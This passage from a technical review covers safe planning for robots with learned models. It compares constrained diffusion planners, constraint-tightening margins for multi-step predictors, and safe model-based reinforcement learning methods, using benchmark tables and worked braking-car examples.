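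All versions of SafeDiffuser satisfied both constraints, with little or no loss in task score. But every plan from the robust version contained a trap. The relaxed and time-varying versions reduced traps without eliminating them, and when they used the formula, only 16 to 18 percent of their plans had two or more trapped states. Over 256 denoising steps, the general solver took about 27 seconds per plan, compared with 1.8 seconds for the formula and 1.5 for Diffuser.

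In the other tests, two simulated walking robots had to keep their heads below a roof, and a simulated arm had to respect its joint limits. A second, speed-dependent version of each constraint required more room when the head or joint was moving quickly towards the limit:

| Robot | Method | Simple limit | Speed-dependent limit | Task score | Seconds per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
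| Walker | Diffuser | −9.375 | −4.891 | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| Walker | Gradient guidance | −0.575 | −0.326 | 0.21 | 0.053 |
| Walker | Robust | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0.183 |
| Hopper | Diffuser | −2.180 | −1.862 | 0.46 | 0.038 |
| Hopper | Gradient guidance | −0.894 | −0.524 | 0.48 | 0.047 |
| Hopper | Robust | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.170 |
| Arm | Diffuser | −0.057 | −0.065 | 0.65 | 0.038 |
| Arm | Gradient guidance | −0.050 | −0.053 | 0.80 | 0.075 |
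| Arm | Robust | 0.072 | 0.069 | 0.93 | 0.088 |

Truncation could enforce the simple limits but not the speed-dependent ones, because it is unclear how to adjust position and speed together. The formula cut the robust version's time to about 0.04 seconds per denoising step on all three robots. On the arm, the constraint raised the task score, perhaps because respecting the joint limits prevented collisions. Xiao and colleagues still consider diffusion models too slow for real robots.

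### Guidance by a safety gradient

Gradient guidance changes each denoising step in the direction that makes the plan safer, but nothing ensures that the change is large enough. *CoBL-Diffusion* (Mizuta and Leung, 2024) made guidance more effective by having the diffusion model generate only the robot's actions. A dynamics model then calculates the states from those actions, so the plan always obeys that model. Guidance changes the actions wherever the plan fails the barrier condition, which is applied here in physical time. A second function guides the robot towards its goal.

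The robot collided in 0.5 percent of 200 simulated trips among eight recorded pedestrians, whose movements the planner knew in advance. It collided in 42.5 percent when the guidance was based only on distance, without the speed at which the robot and a pedestrian were approaching each other. With an older geometric method, the robot had no collisions but moved less smoothly. Mizuta and Leung also added a 0.3 m buffer to the guidance by using a barrier radius of 1 m for a collision radius of 0.7 m. Generating a plan took 4.8 seconds on average.

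### Projection onto the safe set

Projection replaces a sample with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. SafeDiffuser in effect projects each state separately, and *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) identifies this as the cause of SafeDiffuser's traps. Another method, DPCC, projects the whole trajectory and includes an approximate dynamics model among the constraints. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion* objects to this because trajectories early in denoising are supposed to be noisy and physically impossible. Forcing them to obey the dynamics gives the network inputs unlike those it saw in training, which makes the final plan less smooth. The same mismatch between training inputs and later inputs harms the rollouts of one-step models.

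A plan can also fail by requiring actions beyond the robot's limits. *SAD-Flower* (2025) notes that SafeDiffuser constrains the states but does not keep the actions within their allowed range. According to *DDAT* (2025), only two earlier constrained diffusion planners accounted for the dynamics, and they were tested only on simple linear systems.

*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds constraints into the sampling procedure of a trained diffusion model. It presents three algorithms, one of which uses projection. As with SafeDiffuser, a new constraint does not require retraining.

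### Conditioning on a cost budget

When safety data consist only of recorded costs, a planner can condition on cost the way Decision Diffuser conditions on return, so the user can request a plan whose total cost is within the budget. This needs no formula for the unsafe region, so it suits learning from fixed datasets, where the user may know that a drive went wrong but not exactly which states were dangerous.

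However, conditioning on a low-cost label does not guarantee a low-cost plan, and nothing checks the finished plan. It can also select actions that turned out well only by luck, as conditioning on high return did for the driver on the blind bend. A limit on average cost would rule out overtaking there if a crash had a high enough cost, but the model never calculates that average.

*SAD-Flower* compares its method with several others, including a Decision Diffuser conditioned on constraints. It reports that, on simulated walking robots, only its own method satisfied every constraint while staying closely consistent with the dynamics.

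### Coupling diffusion with MPC

MPC can enforce a dynamics model and safety constraints together, but its solver needs a reasonable starting plan. If the diffusion model supplies a poor one, the solver may run out of time before it finds any safe plan. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, therefore used gradient guidance to improve the starting plan and MPC to correct it. For a robot arm with 20 denoising steps, the method works like this:

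1. At each step, the diffusion model makes its usual prediction, and guidance pushes the actions away from obstacles and towards the goal.
2. In the last ten steps, MPC replaces the result with a nearby plan that satisfies the constraints and the dynamics model.
3. The corrected plan becomes the input to the next denoising step.
4. After the last step, the robot executes the first action and the process starts again.

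The training data contained no obstacles. The table shows how often the simulated arm reached its goal while respecting every safety constraint. The DPCC row gives the best of six variants in each scene:

| Planner | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles, scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-SafeMPC | 80% | 100% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| DPCC, best variant | 90% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| CoBL (guidance only) | 5% | 10% | 77.5% | 80% |
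| Diffuser | 5% | 20% | 17.5% | 32.5% |

With fixed obstacles, CoBL reached the goal without a collision in every trial but broke some other safety constraint in 95 percent of them. D-SafeMPC did best in all three scenes with moving obstacles. With fixed obstacles, it trailed DPCC by two trials out of the 20 run for each planner. D-SafeMPC made decisions faster than the other MPC planners, which Sayar and colleagues attribute to its better starting plans.

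The planner knew the obstacles' future positions, which a real robot would have to predict. Sayar and colleagues also ran the method on a physical arm, but they scaled its speed and acceleration settings down to 5 percent to reduce tracking errors. This test shows that the arm can follow these plans when it moves very slowly.

### Searching with a simulator

Barrier methods usually require information about how h changes with the action. This is a problem for a black-box system, which an engineer can run but not differentiate. *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (Liu, Sun and Zhang, 2026) addresses this problem through trial and error in a simulator.

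Their method, TDP-SafeMAP, stops denoising early, once the diffusion model has settled on a general route. It summarises the likely action sequences as a normal distribution and describes each sequence by a few control points B of a smooth curve. A search algorithm called CMA-ES then samples many candidates, runs each in the simulator, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. It minimises

τ · J(B) + ½(B − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (B − μ).

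The second term keeps the plan close to the diffusion model's suggestion, which has mean μ and covariance Σ. J combines penalties for missing the goal, for large or abrupt actions, and for breaking the barrier condition. The safety penalty is essentially

λ · Σ_k max(0, (1 − γ)h(x_k) − h(x_{k+1}))²,

with γ = 0.5 and a very large weight λ. If h falls from 1.0 to 0.3 in one step, the plan is 0.2 short of the required 0.5 and pays 0.04λ, although the state is still safe.

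The simulator calculates every state, so the plan follows the simulator's dynamics. If the simulator is a learned model, all its prediction errors remain. Liu and colleagues prove that plans remain safe despite small errors in the diffusion model's suggestion and in the search, but they assume the simulator is exact. The allowed error also shrinks with the square of a sensitivity term that grows with the horizon, much like the bound from the error recursion. With L = 1.1, the same small error in every action can shift the 32nd state about 200 times as far as the first.

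### When safe plans lead to unsafe paths

Liu and colleagues compared TDP-SafeMAP with Diffuser and SafeDiffuser, using the same trained diffusion model for all of them. The hopper had to stay below a 1.8 m ceiling while replanning 32 steps ahead at every step. The violation rates come from executed movement. The maze columns give the smallest distance between the path and a wall, averaged over five random seeds, with negative values inside a wall:

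| Method | Medium maze (m) | Large maze (m) | Hopper violations | Hopper score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.20 | 0.17 | 6.8% | 0.51 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | −0.13 | −0.16 | 12.4% | 0.45 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | −0.08 | 0.07 | not tested | not tested |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | −0.05 | −0.03 | not tested | not tested |
| TDP-SafeMAP before the search | −0.08 | −0.26 | 13.2% | 0.48 |
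| TDP-SafeMAP | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% | 0.48 |

The hopper result is the clearest evidence that safe plans can lead to unsafe movement. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, SafeDiffuser's hopper plans satisfied the roof constraint. Here, the robot running SafeDiffuser violated its ceiling constraint nearly twice as often as it did with no safety method. The two experiments used different set-ups, so comparing them does not measure the gap between planned and actual movement for a single plan. Traps are unlikely to have caused the violations, since according to both papers they do not arise in this kind of task. SafeDiffuser may have lowered the head's planned height without producing actions that would keep the real head down. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues acknowledged a gap between planning and control.

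The maze results are harder to explain, because SafeDiffuser's theorem should rule out planned states inside a wall. Either one of the theorem's conditions failed, for example because the program had no solution among so many walls, or the measured path differed from the plan. Liu and colleagues blame local traps that arise when the constraint is enforced while the plan is still very noisy. Diffuser probably avoided the walls because the paths in its training data did, whereas Xiao and colleagues had tested obstacles that were not in the training data.

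TDP-SafeMAP had no violations on the hopper but scored slightly lower than Diffuser. It took about half as long as Diffuser when it ran its simulations in parallel on several processor cores, and one and a half times as long when it ran them one after another. In this test, however, it could test its plans in an accurate simulator of the robot.

At every denoising step, *PC-Diffuser* applies the barrier condition to the path that its vehicle model predicts the car will actually drive. The safety filter changes the speed but not the steering, so that avoiding one car does not push the vehicle into another lane. This reduced the collision rate to 10.29 percent in scenarios chosen because the original diffusion planner crashed in all of them. Some of that drop could come from chance, since a planner with random outputs might not crash in all of them again.

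The proof that PC-Diffuser's filter always has a safe option assumes the filter can set speed directly, including to zero. To stop within a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s would have to decelerate at 200 m/s², about 27 times the example car's maximum braking deceleration. The guarantee therefore applies to a simplified vehicle, even though the method aims to certify the path the car actually follows.

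A planner with an exact model of its own robot must still predict how the people around it will move. Mizuta and Leung repeated their pedestrian test with less information about the future, assuming that people would keep walking at their last known speed and direction. The robot collided in 1 percent of trips when the planner had the pedestrians' full 8-second paths, 4 percent when it had only the first 2 seconds, and 19.5 percent when it had only their current positions and velocities. The robot's dynamics and the 0.3 m buffer were the same in every case, so the extra collisions came from errors in predicting the pedestrians.

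## Turning prediction error into safety margins

If the position predicted h steps ahead may be wrong by up to r(h), a planner can allow for the error by keeping that position at least r(h) from the constraint boundary. Control engineers call this **constraint tightening**. The real system then stays within the constraint as long as the error does not exceed r(h).

For the braking car, r(h) is 0.25 m after ten steps, 1.56 m after 25, and 1.67 m once the real car has stopped. The planner now rejects braking from 26 m, which leaves a predicted gap of 1 m, and accepts braking from 28 m, which leaves 3 m. Margins can also be too large. If the planner required 5 m, the car could never park in a garage 4 m deep.

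### Chained and separately measured margins

The error recursion turns a bound on the one-step error into a margin for any horizon, but it has to assume that every new error adds to the old ones. Suppose a lane-keeping system overcorrects, so that an offset of 1 m to the left becomes 0.9 m to the right one step later. The model has learned this correctly, except that each prediction is 1 cm too far left. The errors then partly cancel, because each overcorrection moves the old error to the other side:

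| Steps ahead | Margin from chaining (cm) | Actual error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 0.5 |

An engineer who measures the error separately at each horizon can use a 1 cm margin throughout. The chained margin would be needed only if the model's error also switched sides at every step. If that can happen in use but never happened in the recordings, the measured margin is too small.

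Terzi, Fagiano and colleagues (2018), in *On multi-step prediction models for receding horizon control*, developed this idea for linear systems. They fit a direct multi-step model for each horizon p and calculate its error bound from the same data:

1. Collect examples of past measurements, the inputs that followed, and the output p steps later.
2. Find the smallest error, beyond the known sensor noise, within which some linear model fits every example. Enlarge it, by 20 percent in their simulation.
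3. Keep every model that fits the data within this enlarged error.
4. Choose the model whose predictions differ least, in the worst recorded case, from those of the other models kept. That difference plus the error from step 2, with another safety factor, gives r(p).

The method assumes a stable system and sensor noise of known maximum size. With limited data, step 2 underestimates the true error, so its estimate must be enlarged. The guarantee depends on the assumption that 20 percent is enough, which the data do not prove. In a simulation with 500 measurements, the resulting bounds were far smaller than those from chaining a one-step model. They also shrank as the horizon grew, because the noisy past measurements mattered less and the planned inputs were known exactly.

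These bounds did not immediately lead to smaller margins. *Learning-based predictive control for linear systems* (2018) used direct models to compare plans but still tightened the constraints with a one-step model. In *Robust multi-rate predictive control using multi-step prediction models learned from data* (2021), Terzi, Farina and colleagues used the direct bounds for the constraints too. They proved that these bounds are never larger than the bound for a one-step model iterated p times, because the iterated model is one of the possible p-step models. Their result applies to worst-case bounds, whereas *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* compared average error.

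In the simulation, the output had to stay between −10 and 10. The older method restricted predictions to between −7.7 and 7.7. The new limits ranged from ±7.4 to ±9.3 depending on the step, which reduced the average margin from 2.3 to 1.4. Part of this gain may come from a change in the controller, which applies ten inputs before replanning. The new method guarantees that the constraints always hold if the first planning problem has a solution, but the controller ignores new measurements for a second at a time.

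### Margins for random disturbances

Normally distributed disturbances have no maximum size, so no finite margin covers all of them. Engineers therefore often use a **chance constraint**, which requires the system to stay within a limit with, for example, 90 percent probability at each step. *State space models vs. multi-step predictors in predictive control* (Köhler, Wabersich and colleagues, 2022) compares how one-step and direct models handle such constraints in linear systems. Both lead to the same plan if the engineer knows the system exactly, but the plans differ when the coefficients are estimated from data.

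Chaining a one-step model multiplies its uncertain coefficients, which makes the exact worst case too hard to compute in general. The usual solution is a **tube**, a sequence of regions that together contain every possible trajectory. Restricting the regions to a fixed type of shape, such as a box or an ellipse, keeps the calculation manageable. Any extra space this adds at one step carries over to the next, so the tube can become much too wide, and Köhler and colleagues note that it is hard to know beforehand by how much.

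A direct model's prediction is linear in its coefficients, so the margin has a formula. For a single measured quantity, the constraint k steps ahead is

ŷ(k) + κ·√(zᵀΣ_k z) + c·σ_k ≤ limit,

where ŷ(k) is the prediction, z lists the starting state and the planned inputs, and Σ_k describes the uncertainty in the coefficients. The last term covers random disturbances and uncertainty about the starting state. The middle term depends on the plan. If the engineer is unsure how strong the brakes are, a plan that brakes harder needs a larger margin.

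To guarantee a 90 percent chance of success, the planner can consider a region that contains the true coefficients with 95 percent probability, and require a 94.7 percent chance of success for every model in that region (0.95 × 0.947 = 0.90). This assumes that the engineer knows the size of the disturbances and how errors at different times are related, but in practice these also have to be estimated from data. Direct models also have more coefficients. With six state variables and one input, a one-step model has 42, while the direct model for step 20 has 156. Köhler and colleagues gave no numerical results and called for experiments.

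*Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Balim, Carron and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only noisy measurements of part of the state. It first fits a one-step model and uses it to estimate the hidden state, then fits a direct model for each prediction horizon to those estimates.

They also reduced the margin by allowing only for errors that push the prediction towards the limit, which are the only ones that matter. The region of plausible coefficients used by Köhler and colleagues has to cover errors in every direction, so κ grows with the number of coefficients. In the example below, it rises from 5.7 at one step to 10 at twenty. With the narrower allowance, κ is 1.96 at every horizon.

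The test system was a simulated chain of three masses joined by springs and dampers, with a motor pushing the last one. Balim and colleagues recorded 1,000 steps, fitted the models, and planned 20 steps ahead. Each measured position had to stay below a limit with 90 percent probability at every step. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times and counted how often the planner found a plan that met the tightened constraints:

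| Margin | Plan found |
|---|---|
| Chained one-step model | 0% |
| Direct models, region of plausible coefficients | 58.9% |
| Direct models, errors towards the limit only | 99.2% |

The chained method came from *From Data to Predictive Control* (2024), by the same researchers. The method's margins were so large that no plan satisfied them, although a planner that knew the true system could solve the task.

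With the new margins, positions exceeded the limit in at most 3.7 percent of runs at any step, compared with 10 percent for the planner that knew the true system. The new planner was therefore still more cautious than the constraint required. The violation rate excludes the eight runs in which the new planner found no plan. Each plan also took 40 milliseconds to compute instead of 5.

The 90 percent guarantee applies to each step separately, so if violations at different steps were independent, 88 percent of 20-step runs could break the limit at least once. The guarantee is also an average over all the datasets an engineer might have collected, but a real machine's controller is built from only one. If that dataset gives poor coefficients, the controller could break the limit more than 10 percent of the time. The proof also assumes that the errors in the coefficients follow a normal distribution,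 which they only approach as the amount of data grows. Finally, the planner chooses all 20 inputs at the start and never revises them.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) allows disturbances that are not normally distributed, as long as extreme values are similarly rare. *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems With Noisy Data* (2026) calculates margins for linear systems whose coefficients change during operation.

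A single model can have a separate margin for each prediction step. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) runs a learned model of a building on its own predictions and sets each step's margin from the rollout error measured at that step. This avoids estimating L for a large neural network.

### Replanning with models that disagree

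Most MPC planners replan at every step, which causes a problem for direct models. Suppose the four-step model predicts that the car will be between 0.2 and 0.8 m short of the barrier at time 4. One step later, the three-step model predicts that at time 4 the car will be somewhere between 0.5 m short of the barrier and 0.1 m past it. The planner now rejects the plan it just accepted, and may not find another. A planner has **recursive feasibility** if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Tubes built from a one-step model can provide this, but Köhler and colleagues point out that direct models generally do not. The researchers therefore could not say whether smaller margins would lead to better control once the planner replans.

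*Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (Steffen and Cannon, 2026) solves this by reusing old predictions. If both ranges certainly contain the car's real position, the car must be between 0.2 and 0.5 m short of the barrier, so the planner can keep relying on the earlier range. The earlier plan has no prediction for the new last step, so when that step causes the problem, the planner shortens its horizon. The method also works for nonlinear systems and replans at every step. Steffen and Cannon prove that if the first optimization problem has a solution, every later one does too, and the real system never violates its constraints.

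The proof requires an error bound at every horizon that holds for all states, inputs and disturbances. Steffen and Cannon note that bounds estimated from samples hold only with a certain level of confidence. Their example has two state variables and repeatedly applies a known one-step model instead of using learned direct models. They doubled the error bounds at steps three and four to make the predictions disagree. The ordinary planner would have had no solution at the next two time steps, but reusing old predictions gave a solution at both.

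### Margins corrected during operation

All these margins come from data collected beforehand, so they can be wrong if the system changes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust the margin while a robot is running. The robot's model predicts the next latent vector. When the next camera image arrives, an encoder infers the actual vector, and the distance between the two is the model's latest error.

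A separate network estimates each latent state's **safety value**, which is negative if failure is unavoidable even with the safest actions. An ordinary safety filter switches to a backup policy if the value at the predicted next state is too low. Cao and Bansal's filter instead uses the lowest value it finds within a radius of the prediction. The radius grows with recent prediction errors, so the filter switches earlier when those errors are larger.

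They set the radius by adaptive conformal inference, which ranks past errors to choose it. For a target of 20 percent misses, the initial percentage is 80, which corresponds to the radius that 80 percent of past errors stayed below. In their experiments, each miss raises that percentage by 4 points and each hit lowers it by 1, so the two balance when one step in five is a miss. A maximum radius, based on earlier trajectories, stops the filter from considering states too far from the prediction. The filter uses this maximum at first because it has few errors to rank.

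### Why the ensemble missed the slippery patch

In one test, a simulated car drove on a track with a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three others: LatentSafe, which does not adapt; UNISafe, which treats a state as unsafe when the models in an ensemble make different predictions about what comes next; and ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold when the safety value is inconsistent with the values predicted for later states. All three let the car hit an obstacle, while Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away.

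Disagreement within UNISafe's ensemble was no higher inside the patch than outside it. Every model in the ensemble was trained on drives at normal speed, so they all predicted normal speed and were wrong in the same way. Disagreement can reveal unfamiliar situations, but here the situation looked familiar and only the car's response had changed. ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch because its safety values came from the same incorrect model and remained consistent with it. The error measured from the camera images rose immediately, but it could not have risen any earlier, so the filter would not help a car that reaches the obstacle on its first slippery step.

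### Failures on the robot arm

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model had only its natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by changing the length of its time step or delaying its images. Under these conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled without finishing the task. The new filter had the most successes and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. However, it left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the robot's normal policy had never learned to continue after an interruption.

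In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 successes in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many. When the images arrived ten steps late, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. With 20 failures per condition, small differences could be due to chance. The replays also followed fixed actions until the filter stepped in, so they could not show the stalling seen in simulation.

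### Covering errors and preventing failures

Cao and Bansal prove a guarantee about how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings used on the real arm, in at least three out of four runs the share of such steps is at most

0.20 + 0.25 + 17/T,

where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is 56 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the run resembles the earlier trajectories used to set the maximum radius, which may not be true once the backup policy starts changing what the robot does. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

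Even a radius that covered every one-step error would not guarantee safety, because the safety value also depends on what happens after the next state, and it is computed from the same learned model. Suppose the braking car is 28 m from the barrier at 20 m/s, and the filter must decide whether to let it coast for one more step. If the safety value is the barrier function used earlier for this car, the model gives 1 m for the next state, but the true value is −0.7 m. The model's one-step error is about 0.05, and the lowest value within that radius is still 0.87 m, so the filter lets the car coast, after which a crash is unavoidable. With the 1.67 m margin from constraint tightening, the car would have stopped in time, but an engineer could measure that margin only from recordings of full braking.

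## Whether lower prediction error has meant fewer constraint violations

A more accurate model can reduce violations by helping a planner stay further from danger, but it can also let the planner go closer to the limit with a smaller margin, which does not reduce them. Most studies of safe model-based learning change too many things at once to show how much prediction error affects violations.

### The experiment that would answer the question

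A fair test would change how the model learns and nothing else:

1. Record one dataset and train the same network on it twice, once with a one-step loss and once with a multi-step loss.
2. Give both models to the same planner or policy optimiser, with the same cost function, safety margin, penalties and replanning interval.
3. Measure each model's error at several horizons, both on held-out recordings and on the trajectories that its own policy produces in the real system.
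4. Count the violations in the real system and record the return.

The dataset has to stay fixed because a cautious policy collects fewer dangerous examples. The return matters because a robot that stands still rarely violates a constraint. The test also needs about 2,300 episodes per model to distinguish a violation rate of 2 percent from one of 1 percent, assuming a 5 percent false-positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

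No published experiment in safe model-based reinforcement learning seems to meet all these conditions. Benechehab and colleagues changed only the loss and measured both prediction error and return, but their task had no safety constraint. The linear examples by Somalwar and colleagues, in which the choice of model decided whether the controller stabilised the system, also had no safety constraint. Two safety studies changed the model's training loss, but neither compared a one-step loss with a multi-step one.

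### Why a less accurate model can be safer

Suppose a plan would take a robot 5 cm into an obstacle, so its true clearance is −0.05 m. The planner accepts any plan with a predicted clearance above zero. Here is how three models would judge many plans like this one:

| Model's error | Predicted clearance | Average size of error | Crashes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 m too high | 0.05 m | 0.1 m | 100% |
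| 0.2 m too high or too low, at random | 0.15 m or −0.25 m | 0.2 m | 50% |
| Always 0.3 m too low | −0.35 m | 0.3 m | 0% |

The model with the smallest error accepts every crash, and the model with the largest error accepts none. Mean squared error and R² ignore the sign of an error, so ranking these models by either would put them in the wrong order for safety.

The second model's random errors become more dangerous when the planner has several options. If it compares ten such plans, each with an independent 50 percent chance of looking safe, the chance that at least one looks safe is 99.9 percent (1 − 0.5¹⁰).

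If an engineer adds a margin equal to each model's error, 0.1 m for the first and 0.2 m for the second, the robot rejects every plan that would hit the obstacle, whichever model it uses. For a safe plan with a true clearance of 0.15 m, the first model always predicts 0.25 m, so the robot accepts the plan. The second predicts either 0.35 m or −0.05 m, so the robot rejects the same plan half the time. With these margins the two models are equally safe, but the more accurate one lets the robot use more of the safe plans.

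### Why better predictions should help

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the simulation lemma to costs:

real cost − predicted cost ≤ γβ × (average model error).

Both costs are discounted averages per step, and β is the largest total future cost the policy could incur from any state. The error is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. If this error is zero, the policy's real cost is no higher than its cost in the model, provided the cost function is right.

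The bound is loose unless the error is very small. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, β can be as large as 100. An average error of 0.001 then allows the real cost per step to exceed the predicted cost by about 0.1, or one more unsafe step in every ten. Reducing the error lowers the bound but does not necessarily lower the actual cost.

Accurate long-range predictions also matter because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state **irrecoverable** if it is not yet unsafe but every possible sequence of actions leads to a violation. The braking car is already in such a state 26 m from the barrier, so its planner has to predict the crash before the car gets that close.

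Their method makes violations unattractive by replacing all later rewards with a penalty of −C per step. If every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H* steps, the optimal policy avoids such states when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. Stopping from 20 m/s takes the car up to 27 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must therefore exceed 0.31. For H* = 100, it must exceed 1.73, because discounting makes a distant penalty count for less.

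This result assumes known dynamics. To extend it to a learned model, Thomas and colleagues have the model predict a set of possible next states, and they judge each action by the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, and an action's worst-case value is high enough, the policy's choice is safe. A less accurate model can still capture the true next state by predicting a wider set, but then fewer actions will have a high enough worst-case value. Here too, better predictions mainly give the policy more safe actions to choose from.

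### Fewer violations from pessimism

The practical version of this method, SMBPO, uses an ensemble of one-step models trained by maximum likelihood. It starts 10-step rollouts from recorded states and trains a policy on them. Thomas and colleagues averaged over the ensemble's predictions instead of taking the worst because averaging worked better, but the safety guarantee no longer applies with averaging.

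On four simulated robots, SMBPO had similar or better returns than several safe-learning methods without dynamics models, and far fewer violations. A violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. Setting C to zero turns SMBPO into an older algorithm, MBPO, which had more violations. Larger fixed values of C reduced violations but slowed learning.

These comparisons with C = 0 and with larger values of C keep the model's training loss and the rollout length the same, so the benefit came from the penalty. Better cost prediction cannot explain the benefit, because the engineer specified the unsafe states in advance. Thomas and colleagues did not report prediction error, and the policies collected their own data, so the penalty may have led to differences in the models' accuracy.

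Ma and colleagues penalise uncertain predictions instead. Their method, CAP, adds κ·u(s, a) to the predicted cost of each step, where u estimates how wrong the model might be. After each episode it updates the weight κ:

κ ← κ + α × (real cost − cost limit).

The penalty grows when the real cost is over the limit and shrinks when it is under. In a theoretical version for small systems, u is calculated from how often the data contain each action in each state. For an 8-by-8 grid with four actions, 100 recorded visits and a 5 percent chance of failure, u is 0.89, when the largest possible error is 1. A penalty that large can rule out every policy, so the practical version scales it down.

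On 100 random grids, the agent went through 30 successive policies. Without a penalty, an average of 10.2 of them broke the cost limit. With the adaptive penalty none did, and the return was almost the same (0.49 against 0.50). The next table shows results for a running robot with a speed limit, trained for 100 episodes, and for a racing game in which any skid counted as a violation, trained for 200:

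| Penalty weight κ | Robot: violations | Robot: return | Racing: violations | Racing: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1,588 | 184 | 26.9 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 1,774 | 149 | 35.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,093 | 30 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0 | −37 | 52 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive | 1.7 | 1,456 | 93 | 21.7 |

All versions in the table used the same training loss and the same kind of planner, so neither replanning nor a better training objective explains the fall from 80 violations to 1.7. The paper does not report prediction error, but CAP's penalty on uncertainty may have lowered it indirectly by keeping the robot in familiar situations, where models tend to predict better.

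The adaptive rule also relaxes the penalty whenever the cost is below the limit, which is why the running robot's final cost was 144, just under its limit of 152. With a more accurate model, the robot might run faster rather than lower its cost. An experiment that counted only violations could then miss the benefit, so the ideal test keeps the penalty fixed.

### Low costs from robots that barely move

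*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combines a world model with a learned cost predictor and a constrained planner. The planner simulates many action sequences, adds up the predicted cost of each, and scales the total to the length of a full episode. It then keeps the sequences below the cost limit and favours those with the highest reward. If too few are below the limit, it favours the sequences with the lowest cost.

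Some versions also use a **Lagrange multiplier**, a weight on cost that increases when real episodes incur too much of it. Like CAP's κ, the multiplier can compensate for prediction errors without reducing them. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, but their method combines a new world model, cost predictor, planner and multiplier, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of more accurate predictions.

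In later comparisons, SafeDreamer's costs were low partly because it did so little. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, tested it against their own method, SPOWL, and against TD-MPC2, which ignores safety. Each entry gives the reward and then the cost per episode after 5 million training steps, for robots moving to a goal:

| Robot | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
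|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Car | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 |
| Dog-like robot | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 |
| Ant | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 |

SafeDreamer did not learn the last two tasks at all. On the ant task it couldn't start collecting data, because it requires episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's episodes can end sooner. Its cost of zero on that task therefore doesn't measure how well it predicts danger.

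SPOWL's world model is based on TD-MPC2's, with added cost predictions. SPOWL plans only three steps ahead and compares the planned action with one from a separately trained safe policy. It uses the planned action only if its estimated long-term reward is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its estimated long-term cost is no higher. More than 60 percent of SPOWL's actions came from the planner, and switching between the planner and the policy worked better overall than using either alone.

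Short rollouts, replanning, cost estimates and the safe policy could all have contributed to SPOWL's low costs. Latyshev and colleagues did not report prediction error, so its effect cannot be isolated. SPOWL averages the long-term cost estimates of several trained networks. When they used the lowest estimate instead, the agent underestimated danger and violated constraints more often, although this change did not alter the loss for predicting the next state.

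A short planning horizon can also lead to constraint violations. If a planner looks three steps ahead and ignores violations after that, a limit of one violation per plan would still allow about 70 in a 200-step episode. Latyshev and colleagues found that such a planner needed extremely low limits to stay safe, and these greatly reduced its reward.

### Breaking a long task into short predictions

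*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, a method that avoids long rollouts by dividing the task between two policies. A high-level policy picks a subgoal about ten steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. During training, the world model simulates the low-level policy for a random number of steps, and a cost model estimates whether the final state is safe. ITES trains the low-level policy to avoid unsafe simulated states.

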